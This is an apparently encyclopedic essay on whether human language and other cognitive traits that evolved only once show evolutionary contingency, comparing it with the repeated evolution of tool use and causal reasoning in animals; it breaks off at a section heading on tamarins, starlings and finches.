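# Human language and other one-off cognitive innovations as evidence for evolutionary contingency

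## What does it mean to say that a feature of minds is contingent and evolved only once?

Evolutionary contingency is the idea that living things could easily have turned out otherwise, because their traits depend on past events that did not have to happen. Biologists have mostly debated it using physical traits, such as legs and eyes, and the survival of one ancient animal rather than another, but it applies to minds as well. Tool use seems to have evolved separately in chimpanzees, crows and elephants, since most of the animals between them on the family tree do not use tools. By contrast, humans are the only living species known to have a language with a grammar that can produce an unlimited number of new sentences, though many other animals signal to one another.

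The contrast suggests an argument. If a trait has evolved many times in distantly related lineages, then it was likely to evolve somewhere. If it has evolved only once, even though many other animals had brains, social lives and plenty of time, then its appearance was lucky, and a slightly different past would have left the planet with tool users but no speakers. Both the chances and the count are hard to establish. History happened only once, so it takes care to say how likely an outcome was, and how many times a trait evolved depends on how one describes the trait.

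### Replaying the tape of life

The debate's standard thought experiment comes from the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould's 1989 book *Wonderful Life*. Gould imagined rewinding the history of life to some early point, erasing everything that came after, and letting it run again. If every rerun looks much like the original, then what happened more or less had to happen, but if the reruns make sense and still differ greatly, much of the living world is an accident.

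Gould expected a replay of the tape of life to turn out wildly different. He most liked to imagine starting the replay at the time of the Burgess Shale, a bed of fossils more than 500 million years old that preserves many kinds of animal body, only a few of which left descendants. One of its animals is *Pikaia*, which Gould took to be the first known chordate (the group that includes the vertebrates) and possibly an ancestor of humans. He saw no sign that the survivors were better built than the animals that died out, and he compared the extinction to a lottery, so *Pikaia* might not survive a replay. In a passage that the psychologist Eric-Jan Wagenmakers quotes in Bayesian Spectacles' *Replaying the Tape of Life*, Gould concluded that "the chance becomes vanishingly small that anything like human intelligence would grace the replay".

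The palaeontologist Simon Conway Morris, who had imagined such a rerun a few years before Gould's book, came to the opposite view. He points to the many cases in which separate lineages evolved the same adaptation, and infers that natural selection leads to a limited set of outcomes by many routes.

Wagenmakers raises a difficulty for the thought experiment. Gould wrote of replaying the tape from an identical starting point, but if the laws of nature are deterministic, an identical start gives an identical history, including human intelligence. One can reply that nature contains real chance, or let each replay start from a state that differs imperceptibly from the original. The philosopher John Beatty prefers the reply from chance. In *Replaying Life's Tape*, a blog essay, he observes that Gould's wording shifts between identical and altered starts. He objects to the altered version because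 it leaves out how the small alteration came about, which Gould thought was a matter of luck. Either reply works for the question about language, which is whether speakers appear in most of the histories that branch off from a given point or in very few.

The main contribution of Beatty's 2006 paper *Replaying Life's Tape* was to separate two claims that Gould ran together. The first, unpredictability, is that the same ancestors in the same environment can still evolve in different directions, because mutations arise at random and in no fixed order. The second, causal dependence, is that different ancestors lead to different outcomes even in the same environment. Beatty explains causal dependence with a case where it is absent. A marble at the bottom of a bowl could have rolled there from anywhere inside the lip, so its position does not reveal where it started. Whales, in contrast, still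 show traces of their ancestry. They lack legs for much the same reason fish do, but they descend from four-legged animals and still have the rudiments of a pelvis. Taken together, the two claims imply that an outcome is contingent when it needed, or very nearly needed, a particular past and that past did not guarantee it.

A laboratory experiment illustrates both claims. In 1988 Richard Lenski founded twelve identical populations of the gut bacterium *E. coli* and kept them in identical flasks of broth containing citrate, which *E. coli* cannot eat when oxygen is present. After about 31,000 generations, only one population gained the ability to do so. Zachary Blount, who describes the work in American Scientist's *Replaying Evolution* (2017), then ran the kind of replay that Gould had only imagined. The laboratory had frozen living samples every 500 generations, so Blount thawed ancestors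 from many points in the experiment and let them evolve again. Across more than 40 trillion cells the ability returned 17 times, always in replays that began from generation 20,000 or later. The outcome was unpredictable, since identical populations evolved differently, and it was causally dependent on earlier mutations that happened to make it possible. Once a weak version of the ability existed, natural selection improved it quite reliably.

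The probability of an outcome can change a good deal over time, so anyone who calls it contingent needs to specify when it was contingent. Language may have been unlikely to evolve from the first mammals but fairly likely to evolve from some late ancestor of humans with dexterous hands, a large brain and a cooperative social life. If so, the evolution of such an ancestor depended on luck, but the last steps to language depended little on it. A single origin is compatible with this account and also with one in which the last steps depended heavily on luck too.

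### Whether a trait appears, and what shape it takes

A trait can be contingent in its occurrence, its form, or both. Contingency of occurrence means that whether the trait appears at all depends on earlier events that could easily have gone differently. Contingency of form means that the trait, if it appears, could have had a quite different structure and worked just as well.

Eyes show the difference between contingency in whether a feature occurs and contingency in its form. Orgogozo (2015), in *Replaying the tape of life in the twenty-first century*, cites a count of at least 49 animal lineages that separately evolved organs for detecting light, so the appearance of such organs probably did not depend on one lucky event. Their form is less predictable. The organs fall into six types, including the compound eye of insects and the single-lens camera eye, so an animal under pressure to see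 need not evolve a camera eye. Form is still constrained, since each type has evolved at least five times, and a patch of light-sensitive cells is no substitute for a camera eye when an animal needs a sharp image. The citrate-eating bacteria, by contrast, are a case of contingent occurrence, because eleven populations did not evolve the ability.

For language, the distinction is between whether it was likely to evolve at all and whether it was likely to take its human form. People often treat these as one question. Perhaps it was a fluke that any animal came to speak, but any speaker would have needed something close to human grammar. Or perhaps some kind of language was likely, and the human kind is one of many that would have worked. The argument from a single origin bears on whether language was likely to evolve, but it reveals almost nothing about form because there is no second case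 to compare.

### How biologists count origins

A trait has an independent origin each time it appears in organisms that neither inherited nor copied it from others. Convergence is the evolution of the same kind of trait in separate lineages whose common ancestor lacked it. Biologists infer these events from a family tree of species. They mark which living species have the trait, then look for the history of gains and losses that best explains the pattern. The simplest rule is to prefer the history with the fewest changes.

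*Anolis* lizards in the Caribbean are unusually clear evidence that the same body types can evolve more than once. Cuba, Hispaniola, Jamaica and Puerto Rico each have a short-legged species that lives on twigs and a longer-legged one that lives on tree trunks and the ground. Jonathan Losos and colleagues found in 1998 that the twig lizards of different islands are almost never close relatives, as they would be if the type had evolved once and then spread from island to island. A twig lizard's nearest relatives usually live on the same island and have a different build, so the types must have evolved separately on each island.

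Birdsong is a harder case and closer to language. Songbirds, parrots and hummingbirds are capable of vocal production learning, the ability to acquire or change one's own sounds through hearing others. *Insights into Convergent Evolution From Studying Amino Acid Patterns in Independent Lineages* (Lee, Cho and colleagues, 2025) compares the genomes of 48 bird species and treats vocal learning as having evolved separately in the three groups, because they do not form a single branch of the tree. The case for a separate origin is clearest for hummingbirds. Their close relatives the swifts do not learn their sounds, and neither do most of the orders between hummingbirds and songbirds, so one shared origin would require many losses. Parrots are more closely related to songbirds, but two groups are closer still: the New Zealand wrens and the suboscines (a large group of perching birds). Researchers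 generally class both as non-learners. If the common ancestor of parrots and songbirds already learned its calls, this pattern requires one gain and two losses, whereas two separate gains explain it with one change fewer.

The count favors separate origins of vocal learning in parrots and songbirds by only one change, which is a thin margin. *Vocal convergence and social proximity shape the calls of the most basal Passeriformes* (2024), a study of the New Zealand wrens, discusses the hypothesis that vocal learning comes in degrees and consists of several partly separate abilities. One of these is vocal convergence, in which individuals come to sound alike (this is unrelated to convergence between lineages). If the wrens count as learners on that basis, an early shared origin needs only one gain and one loss, while separate origins in parrots, wrens and songbirds need three gains, so the count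 favors a shared origin instead. Weighting gains and losses equally also gives separate origins an advantage if complex abilities are easier to lose than to gain. This doesn't overturn the standard view that full-blown song learning arose separately in parrots and songbirds, but it does mean that the number of origins depends partly on how researchers define the trait.

Lineages that evolve a trait separately may also build it from some of the same inherited parts. *What enables human language?* (Arnon, Carmel and colleagues, 2025) describes growing evidence that distantly related vocal learners recruited similar, very old genetic machinery. Damage to the gene *FOXP2* disturbs speech in humans, and lower activity of the bird version in one brain region disturbs song learning in zebra finches. Because these separate origins of vocal learning share some inherited parts, they are weaker evidence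 about how easily it evolves than the same number of origins from unrelated parts would be.

### Once, under which description and in which histories?

Elephants alone have trunks, if a trunk is a long muscular organ with a fingered tip, able to lift a log or shell a peanut. If the trait is a proboscis, a flexible extension of the nose and upper lip that helps to gather food, tapirs have one too, although theirs is less dexterous. If the trait is a nose with nostrils, elephants are not unusual. Whether a trait is unique therefore depends on grain, meaning how finely the trait is described. The finer the grain, the more traits count as having evolved only once, from hardly any at the coarsest grain to all of them at the finest. The claim that a trait evolved only once is incomplete without a description of the trait.

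Even once we fix how finely to describe a trait, it can be unique without having arisen by luck. One hypothesis is that the elephant's trunk is an extreme result of a common trend. Large plant-eaters take big, coarse mouthfuls, and many, such as moose and giraffes, have evolved long lips or tongues to pick out the better parts. More of the same pressure, over a longer time, would produce a trunk. A rival hypothesis is that elephant ancestors lived partly in water and used the trunk as a snorkel, and only later, on land, began grasping with it. This would have required several particular events in the right order. The trunk is unique under both hypotheses, but only the second makes it look like an accident.

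The claim that a feature of minds is contingent is also incomplete unless it specifies which histories are being compared, because a trait can be rare in one set of histories and common in another. Philosophers of biology call this set the modal range. It might contain every replay of evolution from the Cambrian, every replay from the split between the human and chimpanzee lines some six million years ago, or the evolution of life on all Earth-like planets. Someone can consistently think that language is unlikely across replays from the Cambrian but likely across replays from the human-chimpanzee split.

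Repeated traits need a specified range as much as unique ones do. Caribbean anole lizards repeatedly evolved similar forms, but Blount suggests that their ancestors arrived with bodies that needed only changes of proportion, such as longer legs or larger toe pads. Their record shows how anoles tend to evolve on islands, but it is much weaker evidence of how another colonist would have evolved there. The same caution applies to the repeated appearance of tool use among primates. Lineages on Earth are also an imperfect substitute for replays of evolution, since they share ancestors and compete with one another. A likelihood calculation can weigh one-offs against convergences only if both are counted over the same range and at a comparable level of detail.

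"Did language evolve once?" is several questions. Language is a form of communication, which is so widespread among animals that we don't need luck to explain its presence in humans. It is also a system of learned vocal signals, which is much less common. Lee and colleagues list eight lineages that have one: songbirds, parrots, hummingbirds, bats, whales and dolphins, seals, elephants, and humans. The study of New Zealand wrens adds less settled candidates, such as naked mole-rats and musk ducks.

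Recursive syntax is a much narrower description. Syntax is the ability to combine units such as words into structured sequences, and recursion is applying a rule to its own output, so that phrases can contain phrases of the same kind. "The dog that chased the cat that stole the fish" nests one description inside another, and the rule sets no limit on how many more can be added. Under this description, humans are the only widely accepted case. If recursion is not required, the boundary becomes less clear again. *A bounded hierarchy framework for the evolution of syntax* (2025) lists primates, birds and whales that reportedly combine signals into longer sequences.

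The gap between the two finer descriptions makes the argument from luck appealing. *Vocal Learning Versus Speech Evolution* (2025) points out that the ancestors of elephants, bats and vocal-learning birds lived through the same climate upheavals as the ancestors of humans, some of them in the same regions, and none of them evolved speech. This is decent evidence that learned vocal signals do not automatically lead to language. It is weaker evidence that language was improbable for an ape, because those lineages started from very different bodies and ways of life. Arnon and colleagues raise a further problem about how finely to describe language, since some or all of the abilities behind linguistic structure may exist in other species, with only the combination specific to humans. A long enough list of common traits will nearly always fit only one species, so a unique combination proves little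 unless we know that it does something its parts cannot.

Culture divides in the same way. Many animals learn behaviour from one another. Cumulative culture is the narrower category of socially learned behaviour that improves as each generation builds on the last, as boat designs have. Open-ended culture is narrower still, because its improvements keep making new kinds of improvement possible, with no evident limit. A songbird population that slowly refines an inherited song might count as having cumulative culture, but that would not give it anything like the path from writing to printing to libraries. People usually mean open-ended culture when they call human culture unique.

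## Which cognitive abilities have evolved repeatedly?

The claim that language evolved only once means little unless we compare language with other cognitive abilities. The usual comparisons are tool use and causal reasoning, which is working out what makes something happen and acting on the answer. Both appear in animals whose last common ancestor lived hundreds of millions of years ago. It is less clear how often each evolved, partly because of the counting problems described above and partly because experimenters disagree about what the animals in their tests understand.

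### What counts as tool use

Most researchers start from the definition in *Animal Tool Behavior*, a catalogue that Robert Shumaker, Kristina Walkup and Benjamin Beck updated in 2011. Roughly, an animal uses a tool when it holds an object from its surroundings, aims it properly, and so changes the position or condition of another object, another animal or itself. A chimpanzee that pushes a twig into a termite mound is using a tool, but a gull that drops a clam onto a rock is not, because it never holds the rock.

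Tool use in this sense is rare but scattered widely across the animal kingdom. Mongabay's *Hawaiian crow could help us learn about evolutionary origins of tool-using behavior* (2016) gives an estimate that researchers have documented it in less than one percent of known genera (groups of closely related species). *Extending the Reach of Tooling Theory* (Colbourne, Auersperg and colleagues, 2021) counts 221 tool-using genera in the 2011 catalogue, among them apes, monkeys, crows, elephants and sea otters. Some bottlenose dolphins in Shark Bay, Australia, wear sponges on their snouts while searching the seabed for fish, and veined octopuses in Indonesia carry halves of coconut shell to hide in. Digger wasps pound the soil over their burrows with a small stone. Weaver ants hold their silk-producing larvae against the nest to bind it together.

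The total depends heavily on how tool use is defined. Dorothy Fragaszy and Madhur Mangalam proposed a stricter category, tooling, in which an animal must grasp an object and, while still holding it, use it to act mechanically on a target. This excludes dropping and throwing, even though aimed throwing may demand more of the brain than poking with a stick. When Colbourne and colleagues applied the stricter definition to the catalogue, the number of genera fell from 221 to 76. More than half of the remaining records, counting each type of tooling once per genus, rested on anecdotes alone. The only non-primate mammals with better evidence were sea otters, elephants and two kinds of rodent, and the only invertebrates were some ants, some wasps and an assassin bug, so neither dolphins nor octopuses qualified.

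Records of animal tool use can overstate a species' abilities or miss them. In 2020 the press widely covered a report of tool use in puffins, which rested on one distant sighting and an 11-second video in which a stick touches a bird's breast for less than a second. The bird may only have been trying to scratch itself with its beak. The 2011 catalogue had almost nothing on the Goffin's cockatoo, an Indonesian parrot, beyond a story about a pet that hit a bell with a container. A year later researchers discovered that captive Goffin's cockatoos could invent and make stick tools. Most species have never been studied that closely. Of the 105 publications that *Exploring the role of individual learning in animal tool-use* reviews, 73.3 percent concern primates.

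Even so, the strict category has several independent origins. Osvath, Kabadayi and Jacobs (2014), in *Independent Evolution of Similar Complex Cognitive Skills*, put the last common ancestor of birds and mammals at 296 million years ago and that of crows and parrots at 96 million. A shared origin for apes and crows would require a great many lineages to have lost these skills. Cartmill (2017), in *Convergent?*, warns that biologists need to work out the ancestral state before they call a mental trait convergent, because lineages that appear never to have had a capacity may have lost it separately. Loss on that scale is implausible across such large evolutionary distances, though more plausible within a single family.

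### Counting origins among crows

New Caledonian crows, which live on islands east of Australia, cut probes and hooks from plants and use them to pull grubs out of wood. For a long time biologists knew of no other crow that was so naturally skilled with tools. *Discovery of species-wide tool use in the Hawaiian crow* (Rutz, Klump and colleagues, 2016) reported a second, which Hawaiians call the ʻalalā. It had died out in the wild, and all 109 survivors lived in two breeding centres. The researchers tested 104 of them with a log that had food in holes and crevices too deep for a bill. Without training, 78 percent of the birds, and 93 percent of the adults, picked up tools and probed for the food. Most did so in their first trial.

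A simulation based on which birds had shared cages suggested that such a high rate was unlikely to have come from birds copying a single inventor. The team also raised seven chicks that never saw an adult use a tool. All seven eventually tried to reach hidden food with sticks or other objects, and four succeeded during the main trials. ʻAlalā, like New Caledonian crows, seem to be born with a tendency to discover the technique for themselves.

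In the University of St Andrews' *Tropical crow species is highly skilled tool user* (2016), Christian Rutz, who led the study, says that the New Caledonian crow and the ʻalalā last shared an ancestor around 11 million years ago, and he considers it safe to assume that their skills arose separately. The ʻalalā's closest relative, the rook, does not use tools in the wild, so if both species had inherited tool use from that ancestor, it must have been lost at least once since, and probably many times. Young ʻalalā also lack the phase of stereotyped rubbing and probing that young New Caledonian crows go through before they can use a tool properly. The woodpecker finch of the Galápagos probes with sticks too. All three species evolved on remote islands with few predators and little competition for buried grubs, and these conditions probably favoured tool use in each case.

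That count covers habitual tool use. Counting the capacity for tool use may give a different answer. Captive rooks have made tools, and a group of captive blue jays worked out how to rake in food pellets with torn paper. In *Opportunistic Tool Use by Two Unexpected Corvid Species*, Giri and Garcia-Pelegrin (2025) reported that Sunda crows and house crows used a hooked stick to pull food out of containers at Singapore Zoo. They consider whether the ability came from a tool-using ancestor or from a general physical intelligence that may have developed from hiding food. They suggest that the whole crow family shares the mental foundation for tool use and that only some environments bring it out. If so, the capacity evolved once in the family, and habitual tool use evolved at least twice.

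*The flexible, the stereotyped and the in-between* (Colbourne and Auersperg, 2025) describes how hiding food could have led to tool use. Crows that store food push objects into holes, which is already close to probing with a stick, and the crow family inherited this behaviour from its common ancestor. Because the two tool-using island species both inherited it, they are weaker evidence of how easily tool use evolves from scratch. Parrots are better evidence. They do not store food and most do not weave nests, and a Goffin's cockatoo has to grip a stick awkwardly between its tongue and a beak shaped for husking seeds. Goffin's cockatoos still make tools from several materials, and some wild ones make and use sets of them.

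### When one animal invents a tool

In January 2026, two researchers in Vienna reported the first scientific evidence of tool use in a cow. Veronika, a 13-year-old pet in an Austrian village, had been picking up sticks to scratch herself for years. According to *Flexible use of a multi-purpose tool by a cow*, published by the researchers' own university, Vetmeduni, they laid a deck brush in front of her with the bristles pointing left or right at random and recorded which end she used and where. Smithsonian Magazine's *A Cow Named Veronika Can Scratch Her Back With a Broom* reports 70 trials. She preferred the bristles for her back, which she scrubbed with broad sweeps, and the bare handle for her udder and belly, where she moved it slowly and carefully. Researchers had previously firmly established the use of two ends of one object for different purposes only in chimpanzees.

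Veronika's use of a brush is not a new evolutionary origin of tool use. She is one animal with a long life, a meadow full of objects and attentive owners, and nobody thinks natural selection shaped cows to scratch with brushes. Scratching oneself is also a simpler kind of tool use, since the animal only has to relate the object to its own body. Colbourne and colleagues found that more than half of the tooling types in mammals other than primates were directed at the animal's own body, most commonly for grooming. But Veronika's case suggests that the catalogues miss a good deal of latent ability. Antonio Osuna-Mascaró, who ran the trials, told Scientific American that he does not take her for "the Einstein of cows". *Tool Use in Horses* collects 13 cases from horses and their relatives, including seven in which the animal repeated the behaviour more than 20 times.

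Great apes show the same gap between ability and habit on a larger scale. Wild gorillas hardly ever use tools to feed, and wild bonobos use tools almost entirely for social purposes or on their own bodies. But in one study of captive gorillas, nearly all the adults and adolescents had begun using tools without being taught, and bonobos in zoos and sanctuaries match chimpanzees in the variety of their tool use. Experimenters have also trained marmosets, Japanese macaques and degus (a Chilean rodent) to use tools, sometimes over thousands of trials, though none of these species habitually uses tools in the wild.

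Many animals could acquire tool use, but few use tools. One explanation is that tools are seldom worthwhile, because a better beak or claw does the job more efficiently. Colbourne and Auersperg argue that most animals lack the urge to combine objects for its own sake. Their best evidence comes from experiments in which nine species of parrot and three of the crow family received wooden rings, balls, cubes and sticks, along with boards of holes and poles, and no reward for playing with them. The tool-using species combined the objects most often. Only Goffin's cockatoos and young New Caledonian crows combined three loose objects at once, and the cockatoos did so before any bird in their group had used a tool. The evidence is correlational and comes from a dozen species, so it can't show that the urge to combine objects generally precedes tool use.

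Tool use has evolved repeatedly and seems within reach of many lineages that have some way of gripping things. It is not inevitable, however, because whether it becomes a habit depends on local circumstances that are far from guaranteed, such as the absence of woodpeckers on an island.

### Tests of causal understanding

Since the 1990s, experimenters have tried to determine whether animals that use tools understand cause and effect. A crow that picks a long stick for a deep hole may know why a short one would fail, or it may have learned only that long sticks work.

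The trap-tube, the oldest of the standard tests, is a clear horizontal tube with food inside and a pit in the floor. The animal has to push or pull the food out by the end that avoids the pit. Elisabetta Visalberghi and Luca Limongelli gave the problem to four capuchin monkeys in 1994, and one learned to solve it. When they rotated the tube so that the pit was in the ceiling and could not catch anything, the monkey kept pushing from the same side, as if it had learned a rule about where to insert the stick but nothing about falling. This looked like strong evidence against causal understanding until 2005, when Francisco Silva and colleagues gave similar problems to adult humans, who also kept avoiding a harmless trap. Avoiding such a trap has no disadvantage, so the choice doesn't reveal much about what a monkey or a person understands.

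Later versions of the trap-tube test use two traps, one of which is harmless, and then change the traps' appearance to test whether the animal still succeeds. Amanda Seed and colleagues gave such a tube to eight rooks in 2006. Seven learned it, but only one of them also solved two further tubes in which the earlier visual cues no longer helped. Alex Taylor and colleagues tested six New Caledonian crows in 2009, and three solved the first tube. The same three also solved a trap on a table, which works the same way but looks quite different, though they failed when the tube contained both a trap and an ordinary hole. Memory of the tube's appearance can't easily explain the transfer to the table, but only three birds showed it.

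Success on these tests depends on more than causal understanding. Colbourne and colleagues describe two studies in which great apes had to steer food through a vertical maze with traps, some with their fingers and some with a stick. Among apes new to the task, only a few of those using sticks learned to avoid the traps, while those using their fingers did much better. Handling the stick apparently took attention away from the traps. An animal can therefore fail a causal test because its tool is hard to handle, which makes it risky to compare a chimpanzee's score with a crow's.

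The second test comes from Aesop's fable of a thirsty crow that drops pebbles into a pitcher until the water rises high enough to drink. In 2009 Christopher Bird and Nathan Emery gave four captive rooks some stones and a tube of water with a worm floating out of reach. All four got the worm, two of them on the first trial, and they came to prefer large stones to small ones. The birds already knew how to drop stones into a tube from an earlier experiment, so they only had to work out that it would help here.

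In 2014, Sarah Jelbert and colleagues tested six New Caledonian crows on different versions of the water-displacement problem. The crows dropped stones into water rather than sand, chose sinking objects over floating ones and solid objects over hollow ones, and favoured the tube with the higher water level. They failed when they had to account for a tube's width, and when a hidden connection joined two tubes so that stones dropped into one raised the food in the other. The researchers compared the overall pattern of results to that of children aged five to seven.

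A bird's preference over twenty trials could reflect understanding from the start, or it could develop as the bird notices which choice brings the worm closer. In 2017, Stefano Ghirlanda and Johan Lind reanalysed all the published experiments, covering 36 birds, and separated each bird's first choices from its later improvement. They found clear trial-and-error learning on many of the tasks and an initial preference on only a few. In their view, learning also explains the birds' failures, because a joined tube gives confusing feedback. The birds certainly learn quickly which actions move the food, but it remains unproven that they understand displacement, even in part.

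Aaron Blaisdell and colleagues, in *Causal Reasoning in Rats* (2006), tried a more abstract test that needs no tool. Their rats learned that a light was followed by a tone and, in separate sessions, that the same light was followed by food. If the light causes both, hearing the tone is a reason to expect food, because the light has presumably just been on. This inference fails if the rat produced the tone itself. For the test, the experimenters added a lever to the cage. For some rats, pressing it produced the tone, while others heard the tone regardless of what they did. Rats that only heard the tone searched the food tray more than rats that had produced it. When the experimenters had instead paired a sound directly with food, it made no difference whether the rat had caused the sound.

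This is the difference between seeing and doing, which is central to theories of causation. A falling barometer predicts rain, but pushing the needle down doesn't cause it. In 2009, Dominic Dwyer and colleagues proposed a more mundane explanation: rats busy with a lever have less time for the food tray. Blaisdell's best answer is the rats that pressed the lever for a direct signal of food, since the lever should have distracted them just as much. If the result holds, rats treat the effects of their own actions differently from events they only observe, even though they have no special talent for tools.

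### Regularities or hidden causes?

In their review *Causal Cognition in Human and Nonhuman Animals* (2007), Derek Penn and Daniel Povinelli accepted that animals do more than the simplest theories of association can explain. But they argued that nothing in the experiments requires an animal to think about a cause it cannot perceive. People explain a fallen cup by gravity and a sinking stone by its weight, and they apply the same idea to situations that look nothing alike. An animal could instead learn many regularities about what it sees and feels, such as that things drop when there is no surface under them. It could then avoid traps and choose stones over corks without a concept of gravity or weight.

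The best reply is to find cases in which animals treat a causal cue differently from an equally visible cue with no causal connection. In a 2008 experiment with chimpanzees, Daniel Hanus and Josep Call hid food in one of two closed cups on the ends of a balance. When the balance tipped, the chimpanzees chose the lower cup from the first trial on. They had no such preference when something other than the food had lowered the cup. An animal that had only learned to choose low cups would have chosen the lower cup in both cases.

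*Neural Processes Underlying Tool Use in Humans, Macaques, and Corvids* lists a similar result among the achievements of crows. Jelbert and colleagues first taught some New Caledonian crows that only light objects would earn food when dropped into a dispenser, and taught others that only heavy ones would. The crows then watched two unfamiliar objects hang in front of a fan, which blew the light one about. In 73 percent of trials they went first to the object of the correct weight, without having handled either one. When the fan was off, they chose at random.

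Penn and Povinelli could answer that a crow has spent its life among leaves and twigs and may have learned that things which flutter are easy to lift, which is still a link between something it sees and something it feels. But one can describe almost any success this way after the fact, and then the objection no longer predicts what animals will fail to do. Barton and Barrett, in *Embodied cognitive evolution and the limits of convergence*, think such disputes never end because an experiment can be consistent with an inner representation without ruling out alternatives like this one, so sceptics can always ask for more evidence. They propose giving up the search for representations that exist apart from an animal's ways of sensing and moving.

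Someone who knows what causes an effect can often produce it in a way they have never tried before. Experiments can settle whether animals can do this too, without resolving the dispute about concepts of gravity.

### Learning a cause and making a new one

Causal learning means learning which events, including one's own actions, lead to others. Causal intervention, in the demanding sense used here, means devising a new action to produce an effect one has only observed. For example, a person who sees wind shake fruit from a tree might then shake the branch to get more. The rats in Blaisdell's experiment did not intervene in this sense, because they pressed the lever before they learned what it did.

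In *Of Babies and Birds* (2014), Taylor, Alison Gopnik and colleagues tested New Caledonian crows and two-year-old children. Both could see that a reward appeared when a block moved in a certain way, though they had not set out to move it for that purpose. The children then picked up the block and made the same thing happen, but the crows did not. This suggests that making elaborate tools, as these crows do, is not enough to produce this ability.

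Ivo Jacobs and colleagues replied in 2015 that crows had already made such interventions. In earlier work, some New Caledonian crows had learned to collapse a platform by pushing it with their beaks and had then dropped stones on it without being taught to. Taylor's group answered that these birds had felt the platform give way under their own push, so they were extending an action that already worked. The distinction is fair, but it narrows the disputed ability. The crows' failure was also on only one apparatus. Elizabeth Bonawitz and colleagues found in 2010 that two-year-olds have similar trouble. Toddlers who had learned to expect one event after another often did not try to produce the first unless they had seen a person start it.

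Chimpanzees come closer. In a 2019 experiment by Claudio Tennie and colleagues, 17 chimpanzees watched a person press two buttons. Juice flowed just after she pressed one button and just before she pressed the other, so each was paired with juice equally often. When the chimpanzees could press the buttons themselves, they preferred the one she had pressed before the juice flowed, from their first trial. They had learned a cause purely by watching, but they had also seen someone perform the action they needed, so they did not have to invent it.

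Studies so far have found coarse causal learning in rats, crows and apes, but there is good evidence only in humans for the ability to devise a new intervention from observation alone. If further work shows that chimpanzees also have this ability, they and humans probably inherited it from a common ancestor, in which case it would still have evolved only once, but earlier. Evidence of a second origin would have to come from more distantly related animals, such as crows or parrots.

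### How much of the repetition is independent?

An ability can be widespread without having evolved many times. Fish, insects and rats can all learn that one event predicts another, and mammals and birds very probably inherited this basic ability from a common ancestor. Blaisdell's rats may show how much this inherited ability can do, in which case they are not evidence of a separate origin. The abilities that set crows, parrots and apes apart from most of their relatives are better candidates for convergence. Tool-using birds have larger brains on average than other birds, and Lefebvre, Nicolakakis and Boire (2002) suggested that the cognition behind tool use evolved together with large brains repeatedly in several orders of birds.

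Similar behaviour is weak evidence of a similar mechanism. Barton and Barrett point out that complex behaviour need not come from complex mechanisms. Digger wasps of a given species all pound the soil in much the same way, and the two genera that do so are related, so the behaviour is probably an inherited routine with a narrow use. By contrast, a chimpanzee community may use 6 to 22 kinds of tool, and neighbouring communities differ. The difference between wasps and chimpanzees is one of degree, because New Caledonian crows inherit their basic stick use but still vary it a great deal. Some of the crows' more elaborate leaf tools occur only in certain areas and may depend on learning from parents, so they are part of the evidence on animal traditions.

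The figure of 221 genera should not be compared with the single origin of human language, because it includes inherited routines as well as flexible skills and counts close relatives separately. A cautious count by broad group gives at least three origins of flexible tool use, in primates, the crow family and parrots, and perhaps more if capuchins and apes acquired it separately. Three origins are enough to show that the trait did not need one particular ancestor or one kind of brain. But they are a small sample for estimating how often tool use would appear if evolution ran again, especially since all three groups had already inherited backbones, good eyesight and the ability to learn from the consequences of their actions.

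## Can any other animal use recursive syntax?

Recursive syntax, the nesting of phrases inside phrases, is the usual example of a cognitive ability that evolved only once, whereas flexible tool use evolved several times independently. Experimenters have looked for recursion in monkeys and birds for more than twenty years, and several teams have reported finding it. Critics accept most of the data but dispute the interpretation, because an animal can produce a sequence that looks nested without using recursion.

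### Phrases inside phrases

The sentence "The mouse the cat chased escaped" has one clause in the middle of another:

[ The mouse [ the cat chased ] escaped ]

Linguists call this centre-embedding. The inner clause splits the outer one, so a listener has to keep the mouse in mind until its verb arrives. Nothing in the grammar prevents a speaker from doing it again:

[ The mouse [ the cat [ the dog bit ] chased ] escaped ]

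Most people need a moment to work out who did what here. The last noun goes with the first verb, and the first noun with the last verb. If A stands for a noun and B for its verb, the order is A₁A₂A₃B₃B₂B₁. A computer would typically handle this with a stack, a kind of memory in which the last item added is the first removed.

Many linguists trace all such structures to a single operation called Merge. Bolhuis, Tattersall and colleagues (2014), in *How Could Language Have Evolved?*, define it as taking two elements, *a* and *b*, and forming the set {*a*, *b*}. Merge turns "the" and "apples" into {the, apples}, which it can then combine with "ate" to form {ate, {the, apples}}. Because Merge can always use its output again, there is no longest phrase. It can also reuse part of a phrase it has already built. In "Guess what boys eat", "what" is the object of "eat" but comes before "boys". Merge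 first builds {boys, {eat, what}} and then combines this with a copy of "what" to give {what, {boys, {eat, what}}}. English speakers pronounce only the first "what". Bolhuis and colleagues also think Merge appeared in one rapid step, but the definition doesn't depend on that.

Merge concerns how words group together, not the order they come in. "Unlockable" can mean "impossible to lock", which is {un, {lock, able}}, or "possible to unlock", which is {{un, lock}, able}, and it sounds the same either way. This makes Merge difficult to study in animals, because an experimenter can observe only the order in which an animal hears or produces things and has to infer the grouping.

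### What a sequence test can prove

The first experiments compared two patterns. In (AB)ⁿ, the unit AB repeats *n* times, as in ABAB or ABABAB. In AⁿBⁿ, *n* As come before *n* Bs, as in AABB or AAABBB.

The patterns differ in how much memory they require. A machine that has ten internal states, reads one symbol at a time and remembers only its current state can check (AB)ⁿ, which needs one state for when an A should come next and another for when a B should. It cannot check AⁿBⁿ for every *n*. Zero to ten As makes eleven possible counts, but the machine has only ten states, so two different counts must leave it in the same state. If it accepts the right number of Bs after each of those counts, it will also accept a string in which the numbers of As and Bs differ. A larger machine has the same problem with longer strings. Linguists call (AB)ⁿ a finite-state pattern and AⁿBⁿ a context-free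 one, and centre-embedding is context-free.

This proof applies only if *n* has no limit. Experiments with animals have mostly used an *n* of two or three, so the whole "grammar" consists of AABB and AAABBB, which an animal can memorise. Even for large *n*, an animal could recognise the pattern with a single counter that goes up with each A and down with each B. *Artificial grammar learning meets formal language theory* therefore calls AⁿBⁿ the "counting grammar", but counting the nouns and verbs in a sentence does not show which noun belongs to which verb.

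| What the animal does | Tells AABB from ABAB | Rejects AAABB | Rejects A₁A₂B₁B₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notices a single switch from A to B | Yes | No | No |
| Memorises AABB and AAABBB | Yes | Yes | No |
| Counts As and Bs | Yes | Yes | No |
| Matches each B to its own A, last one first | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Only the last column separates nesting from the simpler methods, and a test can include it only if each A has a particular partner. Even then, an animal might learn the correct order for strings of one length without learning a rule that extends to others. *Discovery of a Recursive Principle* reserves the term recursive generalization for success at a deeper level than any in training. In its second experiment, people saw one, two and three levels of embedding, and only about 40 percent of them correctly handled the first four-level sequence they met.

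### Tamarins, starlings and finches

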